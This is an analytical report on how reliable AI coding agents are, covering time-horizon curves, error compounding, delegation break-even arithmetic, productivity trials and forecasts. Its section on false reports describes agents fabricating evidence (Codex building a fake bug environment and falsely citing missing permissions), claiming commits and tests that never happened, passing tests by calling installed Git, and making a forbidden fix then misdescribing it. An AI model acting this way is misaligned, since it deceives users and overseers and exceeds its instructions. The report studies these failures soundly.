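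In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the gap is much wider in real work, using figures that OpenAI and Google released in late 2026 on how their own staff use agents. At a stricter standard of 80% success, the agents managed tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's allowance for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The horizons predicted from benchmarks were, by his estimate, 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

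Those ratios compare real work with an extrapolation, because the predictions come from a general index of model ability. Naam quotes an 80% value of four hours for Mythos Preview, which comes from METR's own measurements and is 15 times OpenAI's figure. That comparison is still rough, since the models and dates differ. Part of the gap also comes from how task length is defined. Naam notes that METR expected an expert in the field to be up to ten times as fast as its contractors, so a job that counts as two hours in the benchmark might count as 12 minutes inside a company. Messier work probably accounts for some of the rest, since METR's original study found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

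## How small errors add up over many steps

An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks is of limited use for unsupervised routine work. Users need to know how short a task must be for the agent to succeed 80% or 99% of the time. That length depends on how errors accumulate during a task and how many of them the agent fixes.

### Multiplying the chances

Suppose a task takes n steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the agent gets all of them right with probability p^n. At 95% per step, a 20-step task succeeds with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%. At 99% per step, the figure is 0.99^20, or about 82%. The table also includes 8 and 60 steps, the lengths of the quick and slow commits in the constructed example.

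| Steps | 95% per step | 99% per step | 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 66% | 92% | 99% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 98% |
| 60 | 5% | 55% | 94% |

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve the formula for the number of steps at which success falls to a given level s, which is ln(s)/ln(p). For a 50% success rate, that is about 14 steps at 95% accuracy per step, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% would look negligible on a test of single steps, but it allows tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

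Real agents can correct many of their mistakes. If an agent gets 5% of its steps wrong but fixes 80% of those errors, only 1% of its steps leave an uncorrected error. The effective success rate is then 99% per step, and the agent completes a 20-step task 82% of the time instead of 36%. In general, if the agent gets a share p of its steps right and fixes a share r of its errors, its effective success rate per step is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − r). Raising r from 80% to 90% therefore helps as much as halving the number of errors.

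Repairs add steps, so an agent that recovers well from errors can be both reliable and slow. In the constructed example, the agent recovered from every failed check and finished the commit, but it needed an hour.

### A half-life for agents

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) applied the same reasoning to METR's results, using minutes of human work in place of steps. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute a person would need for the task. Its success rate on a task of length t is then 2^(−t/h), where h is the 50% time horizon. Radioactive decay follows the same formula, so h is the agent's half-life. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

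The model has one parameter per agent, which determines the agent's horizon at every success rate. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322, times the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon should be about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon was 59 minutes, from which Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, a difference Ord considered within the margin of error. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all go right, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

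People's success rate fell more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate would predict. In METR's data, they completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the 12-hour tasks. Ord gives the constant-rate prediction for 12 hours as 6.25%, but 12 hours is eight half-lives, so the prediction should be 0.4% and the gap is larger than he says. People may be better than agents at repairing mistakes, although Ord points out that mixing people of different ability would produce a similar curve.

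The half-life model fits Claude Opus 4.5 poorly. It predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR's announcement, reproduced in the forum thread *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, reported only 27 minutes. The half-life model also predicts 94% success on 27-minute tasks, so the agent failed at that length about three times as often as predicted.

This one result is weak evidence because both horizons are uncertain. METR's interval for the 80% horizon ran from 7 to 86 minutes, which only just excludes the predicted 93. The interval for the 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and from its lower end the model would predict an 80% horizon of 35 minutes. Both estimates also predate the correction of March 2026. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the mistake had generally made 80% horizons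 too short.

The gap appeared again after the correction. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours, so the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of almost four hours. METR's fitted value was about 70 minutes, a figure calculated for this report from an adjusted figure in the same note.

A large part of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons comes from failures on tasks that should have been easy. When METR counted all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. METR's curve puts the chance of failure on a very short task near zero, so fitting even a few such failures flattens the whole curve and pushes the two horizons apart.

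Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he credits an analysis by Hamilton (2026), who fitted a curve with one more parameter:

probability of success = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the scale and k describes how the failure rate changes with task length. A k of 1 gives Ord's constant rate, and a smaller k means the rate falls. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. Agents therefore do worse on short tasks and better on long ones than a constant rate with the same half-life would predict.

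The extra parameter does not fully account for Opus 4.5. With k at 0.6, its 80% horizon would be about 44 minutes. Getting down to 27 minutes requires a k of about 0.48, but Hamilton's estimate of k for Opus was similar to those for other agents. Ord writes that he is puzzled by this and suspects there is too little data on any single model.

### What the test refutes

The curves do not show that an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets into a task, because the short and long tasks are different tasks. Ord noted in 2025 that mixing easy and hard tasks can make a constant failure rate look like a falling one. In the following invented example, the agent has a half-life of ten hours on half the tasks and 30 minutes on the other half.

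| Task length | Suitable tasks | Unsuitable tasks | All tasks | Constant rate fitted at 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 97% | 50% | 73% | 73% |
| 1 hour | 93% | 25% | 59% | 54% |
| 2 hours | 87% | 6% | 47% | 29% |
| 4 hours | 76% | 0.4% | 38% | 8% |

The failure rate is constant within each task, but the average success rate falls much more slowly over many steps than it would if every task had the same failure rate. This is because most of the longer tasks that the agent completes are ones that suit it.

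Even a perfect half-life curve could come from either random slips or consistent failure on certain kinds of work. Suppose a four-hour task has eight half-hour parts. One agent might have a 92% chance of passing each part. Another might pass almost all ordinary parts but almost always fail a rare kind that makes up 8% of them. Both agents would succeed on about half of all four-hour tasks and a quarter of eight-hour ones.

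The difference matters when a user is deciding whether to retry. If the failures are random slips, a second attempt raises the chance of success from 50% to 75%. If the task contains a part the agent cannot do, a hint from a person would help more than another attempt. Rare obstacles of this kind would also explain how an agent with a horizon of several hours can get stuck on a half-hour job.

Rare obstacles spread evenly over all tasks would still produce a half-life curve, so they cannot by themselves explain the 27 minutes. They could explain it if they were much more common in some kinds of task than in others. Opus 4.5's results suggest that they are, because it did better on some longer tasks than on shorter ones, which task length alone cannot explain. According to a comment in the forum thread, it completed about a quarter of the tasks that were two to four hours long, most of which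 were in cybersecurity, but about half of those that were four to 16 hours long.

The 80% horizons are therefore evidence against a single failure rate across all the tasks in METR's collection. They are compatible with a failure rate that stays constant within each task, or even one that rises during the task.

### What repeated runs add

METR runs each agent several times on the same task, which helps to separate random errors from fixed obstacles. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that in 83% of METR's sets of runs, the agent either succeeded every time or failed every time. The expected share would be about 60% if the runs were independent and task length largely determined the chance of success. The higher share supports the idea that tasks contain obstacles that an agent reliably passes or reliably fails.

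Zhao also used the repeated runs to check whether the failure rate falls as an agent works through a task. If the rate is constant, succeeding twice on a one-hour task is exactly as hard as succeeding once on a two-hour task, because both require two hours without a failure. If the rate falls, the two one-hour successes should be harder, because the agent has to twice get through the early period, when failure is more likely.

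Succeeding twice at a task turned out to be easier than succeeding once at a task twice as long. For the 20 models in METR's newer data, the median estimate was that two successes were as hard as one success on a task about 1.6 times as long. None of Zhao's main tests gave clear evidence that the failure rate falls as a task goes on, and for five leading models in the older data the results pointed to a rising rate.

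The evidence for a rising rate is fragile. In the newer data, it disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao used only tasks on which people had been timed. A task's difficulty for an agent may also grow faster than the time it takes a person, which would produce the same pattern. Zhao says AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation, which he then checked. To settle the question, researchers would have to give agents the same task at several lengths.

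### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues used an artificial task. They gave a model a list of common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure had to come from carrying out the instructions.

All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best of these, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. Each addition was scored separately, so an earlier wrong total did not automatically make later turns wrong.

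To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers and varied how many of the replacements were wrong. Even when all of them were correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which they attribute to the length of the context. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors.

Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models learn in training to produce a likely continuation of their context, and a likely continuation of a series of wrong answers is another wrong answer.

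By contrast, Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering kept a level accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also greatly increased the number of additions a model could carry out in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, even the largest models managed no more than about six, while GPT-5 with reasoning reached 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432.

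Most coding agents now use reasoning models, so this effect is probably weaker than it was in 2024. Sinha and colleagues also found it in more realistic agent benchmarks, though none of those they name involves programming. Unlike a model doing the running-sum task, a coding agent can use a compiler or tests to reveal errors. But a wrong conclusion about the cause of a bug may not produce an error message, and it stays in the context while the agent builds on it. For models without reasoning, removing earlier turns from the context reduced the effect, while asking them to check their own answers did not fully remove it. This is a reason to restart a stuck agent with a short note instead of letting it continue with a long record of failed attempts in its context.

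### When an agent fails to recover

An agent can receive a clear error message and still fail to recover. ExecutionAgent and the desktop agent that was stuck in the browser settings both kept repeating actions that had already failed. In the formula, r is close to zero for such an error because each new attempt repeats the last one. The model of independent steps is too optimistic here because it gives every attempt a new chance of success.

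Impossible tasks are worse, because the only good outcome is an early report that the job can't be done. Devin spent more than a day on the Railway deployment without reporting that. A higher p does not help much here, because the agent has to judge the whole run instead of the latest result to recognize that a series of failures has a common cause.

In both cases the user can at least see that the work is unfinished. A false report of success removes that safeguard.

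### Reports of work that was not done

The programmer Dan Luu describes a case from 2025 in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*. He asked Codex to find the commit that had introduced a user interface bug, and told it which dates to search between. Codex first named a commit from after that period. When Luu objected, it made one or two more suggestions that were obviously wrong, and then a plausible one. He asked it to prove or disprove this theory, and it reported that it had written a test and confirmed that the commit had introduced the bug.

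Luu then asked for a video of the bug in the project's normal browser environment. Codex falsely said it lacked the necessary permissions and offered a recording made with a browser-automation tool instead. The video showed the feature working before the commit and failing after it. Luu was still suspicious and tried both versions by hand. Codex had built an artificial environment that imitated the bug, and the commit it had named was not shown to be the cause.

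Each time Luu asked for evidence, the agent produced something more convincing, but none of it came from the real program. Chacon's agents had similarly passed Git's tests by calling the copy of Git already on the machine. An agent under pressure to show a result may produce evidence of a result it hasn't achieved, so a check is much more useful if the agent does not control it.

Agents also make simpler false reports, such as saying they made a commit when they didn't. Evdokimova (2026), in *“Commit created” — but it isn’t*, quotes a senior developer she interviewed: "The agent told me the commit was created. It wasn't." She then went through public issue reports on Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, and a Cursor forum thread about Gemini, and found reports of agents claiming commits that were on no branch, files they had never written and tests they had never run.

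Evdokimova is a product manager at a company that sells a coding agent, and she recommends its way of keeping records outside the chat. Because issue trackers collect complaints, her search shows that the problem occurs with several products but not how often. Her advice is easy to follow with any agent. A user can run "git log" to see whether the commit exists, which is more reliable than reading output the agent has pasted into the chat, since the model may have written that output itself.

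Agents sometimes misdescribe their changes in commit messages. In *The commit message was the whole instrument panel*, Cockayne (2026) describes telling an agent to find out why an automated build was failing, but not to fix it. The agent fixed it anyway and claimed in its commit message to have added a configuration file that was already in the repository. This bothered Cockayne more than the unauthorized fix, which he could undo, because he uses commit messages to decide which changes to inspect when an agent works unattended. Reading "git log" would not have exposed the error.

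False reports lower the share of errors that get fixed. Suppose again that an agent gets 5% of its steps wrong, and that the agent and its user together normally catch four errors in five. If misleading reports cut this to two in five, the effective success rate per step drops from 99% to 97%, and success on a 20-step task drops from 82% to 54%, even though the agent makes no more errors than before.

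Luu still uses agents heavily. He reports that having independent agents repeatedly check an alleged bug substantially reduces false findings, and that requiring a video or similar record helps somewhat. Given his experience with Codex, the record also needs checking.

### Has reliability kept pace?

Agents with the same average success rate can behave very differently. An agent that averages 60% might have a 60% chance on every task, in which case it would succeed four times in a row on only 13% of them. Or it might always complete the same 60% of tasks and never the rest, so its rate of four successes in a row would also be 60%. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), a paper on desktop agents, therefore reports the share of tasks that an agent completes on every run alongside the average. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also measures whether the agent takes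 a similar path and uses similar resources each time. For example, an agent might always make the commit but need one minute on Monday and an hour on Tuesday.

Zhao cites a 2026 preprint by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría on METR's tasks. On average across models, the task length at which all four of four runs succeeded half the time was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon, which is based on single runs. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard, this length would be 5.3 times shorter than the ordinary horizon for a curve with a slope of b = 1. Agents are therefore more consistent than their average success would suggest, mainly because they fail some tasks so consistently.

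Until early 2025, the stricter 80% horizon grew about as fast as the usual 50% horizon. In the data that Ord used, the 80% horizon doubled every 213 days and the 50% horizon every 212. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, however, the 50% horizon grew almost fivefold, from 59 minutes to 289, while the 80% horizon less than doubled, from 15 minutes to 27. Opus 4.6 raised the 80% horizon to about 70 minutes, but that was only a tenth of its 50% horizon, compared with a quarter for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

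On METR's standard curve, reliability improved a great deal in a year but more slowly than average success. METR found that reasonable alternative curves raise the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100% and lower their 50% horizons by up to 35%, which could close most of the gap. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that the published 80% horizons are off by about a factor of ten because tasks of the same length differ so much in difficulty. METR describes the 50% and 80% trends as very similar.

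There is no sign that consistency between runs has fallen behind. Zhao estimates from the newer data that, for the leading models, succeeding twice on a task was as hard as succeeding once on a task 1.4 times as long. For all models, the figure was 1.6 times. Zhao does not interpret this difference, because it may come from where METR's tasks lie on each model's curve.

For a chore such as a commit, most people would expect a success rate closer to 99%, and nobody has reliably measured how long a task agents can complete at that rate. METR does not publish this 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Hamilton's curve fits the existing data about as well as METR's does, but according to Ord, it gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long.

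## Whether agents save people time

Whether an agent saves time depends on hands-on time, the time a person spends instructing, watching, checking and repairing. If an agent takes an hour to make a commit, a user who watches the terminal throughout spends the whole hour, while one who types a sentence, works on something else and later looks at the result spends a minute or two. Running time matters only if the user has to wait for the result.

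### The break-even condition

Delegating a task saves time when

instructing + checking + expected repair < doing the task by hand

Checking time includes time spent watching the agent, and time spent waiting for it if the user can do nothing else meanwhile. Expected repair time is the chance that the result needs repair multiplied by the time the repair would take.

The following numbers are invented. In both cases, a failed attempt means that the user does the whole task by hand.

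| | Slow agent | Fast agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's running time | 60 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Instructing | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Checking | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Expected repair | 20% × 30 = 6 minutes | 50% × 10 = 5 minutes |
| Total hands-on time | 14 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Doing the task by hand | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Result | saves 16 minutes | wastes 3 minutes |

The slow agent saves time even though it takes twice as long as the person would, whereas the fast agent, which is five times as fast as the person, wastes time because the task was short and half the attempts fail.

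If a person has to redo the task by hand whenever the agent fails, the agent saves time on average only if its success rate exceeds (time to instruct + time to check) / (time by hand). This threshold is 27% for the slow agent's task and 80% for the fast agent's. For a commit that takes a programmer one minute by hand, with 20 seconds to give the instruction and 20 to check the history, the threshold is 67%, and an agent that never failed would save only 20 seconds.

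The formula holds only if the user notices a failure and gives up on the agent's attempt at once. Otherwise, fixing the attempt can take longer than doing the task without the agent, as it did for the Answer.AI tester who tried to salvage Devin's attempts at a feature.

### A randomized trial in early 2025

METR tested whether AI tools saved experienced developers time in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it.

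Each developer listed real issues to work on and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on that issue. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and spent an average of two hours on each. They reported their own working time, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for, and usually recorded their screens.

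Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a 39% reduction and machine-learning specialists 38%.

Most participants used Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers used Cursor's chat window or its coding agent on most of the tasks where they could use AI. The trial therefore tested people working alongside AI tools, some of which were agents, rather than handing over a whole task and coming back for the result.

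In the screen recordings that METR labelled, developers spent about 4% of their time waiting for the AI and about 9% reviewing and cleaning up its output. For a task that takes 100 minutes by hand and 119 with AI, that would be about five minutes of waiting and 11 of reviewing, so a faster model would have recovered only a small part of the lost time. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to AI-written code.

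The slowdown was larger on tasks that developers knew well. This fits the break-even condition, since expertise shortens the time a task takes by hand, while strict project standards lengthen checking and repair. One participant who had never used Git hooks estimated that AI saved him three hours on a task involving them. That is plausible for an unfamiliar task, but the participants as a group misjudged how much time AI saved them.

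Participants could always ignore the AI, so it should not have slowed them down if they had judged its usefulness correctly. Becker and colleagues conclude that overconfidence in the tools probably contributed to the slowdown. Developers may also have been slower because they did more work with AI, as they wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work when they had it. But those who said AI had led them to expand their tasks were slowed down less than the others, which is the opposite of what we would expect if extra work had caused the slowdown.

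The trial is good evidence that these developers were not saving time on these projects. Becker and colleagues caution against applying the result to other settings and say it is compatible with large gains on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

### Passing the tests and being ready to merge

In August 2025, METR published *Research Update*, a smaller study of what an agent could deliver on its own. It covers 18 issues from two of the projects in the trial. Maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. METR gave the issues to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the necessary packages already installed, and scored its changes with the maintainers' tests, as SWE-bench does.

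On average, 38% of the agent's attempts passed the maintainers' tests, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the changes by hand and found none ready to merge, including four that had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or substandard documentation, and three had formatting or similar problems. One also had a fault in the core function that the maintainers' tests had missed.

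An agent can save maintainers time even if it never produces a mergeable change. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make one of the 15 changes ready to merge, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. Maintainers took an average of 1.3 hours (78 minutes) to do the work themselves, so a 42-minute repair still saves time if instructing the agent and checking its work take less than 36 minutes.

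The margin is uncertain because METR's staff estimated the repair times without making the repairs, and METR calls the estimates very rough. A maintainer also has to find the faults before fixing them, which could use up much of the 36 minutes. On the other hand, a user could ask the agent to add missing documentation or tests instead of writing them by hand. Both projects have stricter standards than most, so the same changes might have needed less repair in other projects.

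### The second trial and its missing tasks

By late 2025, coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex were much more common, and METR repeated the experiment. METR (2026) recruited 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. It paid them $50 an hour, compared with $150 in the first trial.

Among the ten returning developers, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect. The returning developers' result is a marked change from the 19% slowdown, but METR considers the new data an unreliable signal.

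Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. The lower pay probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

Some participants also did not finish all the tasks they were randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none. If the unfinished tasks were the harder ones, the measured average time without AI would be too short and the measured benefit of AI too small.

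METR believes the true time savings were probably larger than its estimates. That is likely, but it depends partly on developers being right that AI would have greatly sped up the missing tasks, and the first trial showed that such judgements can be badly wrong.

Agents also made time harder to measure. Several developers worked on something else while an agent ran, and had trouble saying how long the original task had taken them. A study of delegation needs to record hands-on time separately from the agent's running time, especially when one person supervises several agents.

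In a later survey, published in May, METR (2026) asked users how much AI helped them. The median estimates were three times the speed but only 1.4 to two times the value of work. The difference makes sense if people use AI partly for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of the groups compared, perhaps because they knew how wrong the participants in the first trial had been.

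### Human help on longer tasks

OpenAI's researchers have moved further towards delegating work to agents. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organization ran for 3.1 hours for every hour of human work. Even if the researchers had only supervised, they could have given each hour of agent work only about 19 minutes of attention.

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them and to estimate how long each task would have taken a person. OpenAI left out cases where the classification of the outcome was uncertain. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person an estimated four to eight hours.

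The figure shows that people were still steering much of the longer work, but not how much time they spent steering. A researcher who spends ten minutes correcting an agent on a six-hour task has saved most of a day, while one who has to return every half hour and work out what the agent has been doing may save very little. Nearly half of the successes needed no intervention, but OpenAI's figures do not include the time people spent on tasks that failed.

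### Twice as many pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company and about 196,000 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set engineers a target of doubling their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. The company did not limit spending on AI tools.

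The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 2.09 times as many, 44.3, in April 2026. Merged pull requests also nearly doubled, although the share that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, a change He and colleagues regard as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers do not seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

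AI may not have caused the whole increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and also compared it with coworkers' output in the same months. Their preferred estimate is that AI use had raised output by 46% by April 2026. Two other methods, which compared adopters only with coworkers who had not yet adopted AI, put the average effect at 14–18%, and neither result was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

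Longer hours explain only part of the growth. The average developer was active on 15.2 days a month, compared with 14.1 before, and the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. Developers were therefore probably spending less time on each pull request, though the study did not record hands-on time.

Much of the pressure moved to reviewers. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company relied increasingly on automated reviews. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a person wrote comments fell from 39% to 21%.

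Whether a company saves time overall by checking code less depends on how many faults it finds later and how long they take to fix. The flat rate of reverted changes suggests that quality did not suddenly collapse, but it would not reveal working code that will be hard to change later. AI-written pull requests that people did review took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge than the same author's other pull requests of similar size.

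### More code than finished software

Work remains after a pull request is merged. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub from their first use of an AI tool to see how much of the gains reached released software. They matched each developer with a similar one from the same week a year earlier, because many developers in the same year might have been using AI without leaving a public trace.

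The table shows the combined effect of automatic code completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work unattended.

| Measure | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%, but only the commit figure includes unattended agents. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that Demirer and colleagues did not calculate these agents' effect on releases, because the agents cannot release software themselves. Without them, commits rose by 140%, which is the fairer comparison with the 30% rise in releases.

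The percentages are also averages across developers, so they do not show how much total output grew. If one developer goes from two commits a week to six and another from 50 to 55, their average increase is 105%, but together they make only 17% more commits. Demirer and colleagues did find larger effects among less active developers.

Agents can help developers produce much more code but few extra releases, because writing code is only one part of the job. Suppose a release takes ten hours of work, four for writing code and six for deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and publishing. If an agent makes the writing four times as fast, the release takes seven hours, and the developer can finish 43% more releases. If the agent wrote the code instantly, the gain would still be only 67%. If the developer still spends four hours on code, they will produce four times as much, but most of the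 extra will wait for somebody to review or finish it.

Demirer and colleagues describe this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If the previous stage produces A times as much and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how strongly the stage depends on the previous one. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more input from the previous stage can replace human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25 (so ρ = −3), which means that such input does not easily replace human effort.

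If θ is 0.5, an illustrative value, 2.8 times as many commits would raise output at the next stage by 24%, and an unlimited supply would raise it by only 26%. If people also doubled their effective work at that stage, output would be 2.3 times as high. Further gains therefore depend mostly on speeding up review and release. The company that He and colleagues studied did this partly by automating review, which helps explain how it merged nearly twice as many pull requests.

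The number of releases is an imperfect measure of finished software, because some releases contain more improvements than others. The data also come from public repositories, so they leave out most software that companies build for their own use. To see whether people used the additional software, Demirer and colleagues looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. More new apps appeared on most of them from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four. Some of these apps may be poor, and people may not have discovered others yet.

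## How fast agents were expected to improve, and what happened

Forecasts about coding agents were mostly about test scores, task length or the share of code that AI would write. Few covered the amount of finished software, where the measured gains are smallest. A forecast could therefore come true even if agents were less useful than its readers expected. However, even optimistic forecasters underestimated how much customers would pay for AI.

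### Forecasts from 2024

Days after Devin launched in March 2024, Bindu Reddy, who runs an AI company, wrote that automated software engineering was "at least 3-5 years" away. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed but added that this was not many years. He expected agents to manage small jobs long before they could write maintainable code, build larger projects and produce software a company could rely on. He also warned that they would tend not to tell a manager that a request was a bad idea. Devin showed this tendency when it spent a day working on the impossible Railway deployment.

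Reddy's forecast would be wrong only if companies automated software engineering before March 2027. They had not done so by late 2026. OpenAI's own researchers still had to intervene in more than half of their agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. But the forecast says "at least", which sets no latest date, so it would look just as accurate if agents had stopped improving in 2024.

In an online discussion of Devin's launch, one commenter bet a friend at even odds that someone would build an agent scoring 80% on SWE-bench within six months. Devin had just scored 13.86%. Another commenter objected that 80% was probably out of reach for any agent, because some tests require details that the issue never mentions, such as the name of a function.

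The bettor lost and paid, and later concluded that the benchmark's faults had probably made the bet impossible to win. But those faults did not decide the outcome. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best score late in 2024, before OpenAI announced its o3 model, as 55% even on SWE-bench Verified, the subset with fewer faulty tasks.

With about a month of the bet left, a third commenter fitted a polynomial curve to the SWE-bench scores of successive models and got an estimate of 80% by November 2025. The commenter called the method very naive and warned that models might have seen the tasks in training.

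The predicted date was very accurate. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 and reported a score of 80.9%, compared with 77.9% and 77.2% for the two other models in the comparison (Kanchwala, 2025, *Anthropic Rolls Out Claude Opus 4.5*).

These scores are for SWE-bench Verified, however, and the curve probably relied mainly on the original benchmark, since Verified had only just come out. A score on the original would probably have been lower. Epoch AI also lists Opus 4.5 at 77% on Verified, just short of the target. The scores probably took a different path from the curve, too. They had reached about 72% by the end of 2024, then rose only nine points in the next 11 months. A polynomial that is still climbing at 80% will soon pass 100%, so it can't describe how scores behave near the top, even if it predicts a date correctly.

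### What 421 forecasters expected of 2025

Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked its readers to forecast the coming year in AI. Most of the 421 respondents had some professional or academic experience in the field. Half of all respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so the group was unusually optimistic about how fast AI would improve.

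| Measure | Value at the time | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (72% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (desktop tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity puzzles) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

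The respondents were too optimistic about only one of these measures, the coding benchmark. Some had argued that its tasks suited reasoning models and that companies put a lot of effort into training models for it. Others expected scores to rise quickly because scores on most benchmarks climb fastest in the middle of the range.

Epoch AI found the shortfall puzzling. It doubted that faulty tasks were responsible, because earlier analyses had put the error rate among tasks at 5–10%. OpenAI's February 2026 audit implies a rate of at least 16%, which makes faulty tasks a more plausible explanation.

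The revenue forecast was too low partly because the survey's starting figure was out of date. The three companies' revenue was probably about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. But even tripling from there, the upper end of what many respondents assumed, would have brought it to only $19.2 billion.

### Ninety percent of the code

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the best-known forecast of the period on 10 March 2025. He thought AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" in three to six months and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in 12 months (transcript of *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Council on Foreign Relations, 2025).

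The first date fell between June and September 2025, and the second in March 2026. Amodei did not say whose code he meant, so the fairest test is a company that uses agents as much as it can. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, eight months after the first window ended. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025. If it was only just above 80% in May 2026, people were still writing almost twice as much of the code as Amodei had forecast for the first date.

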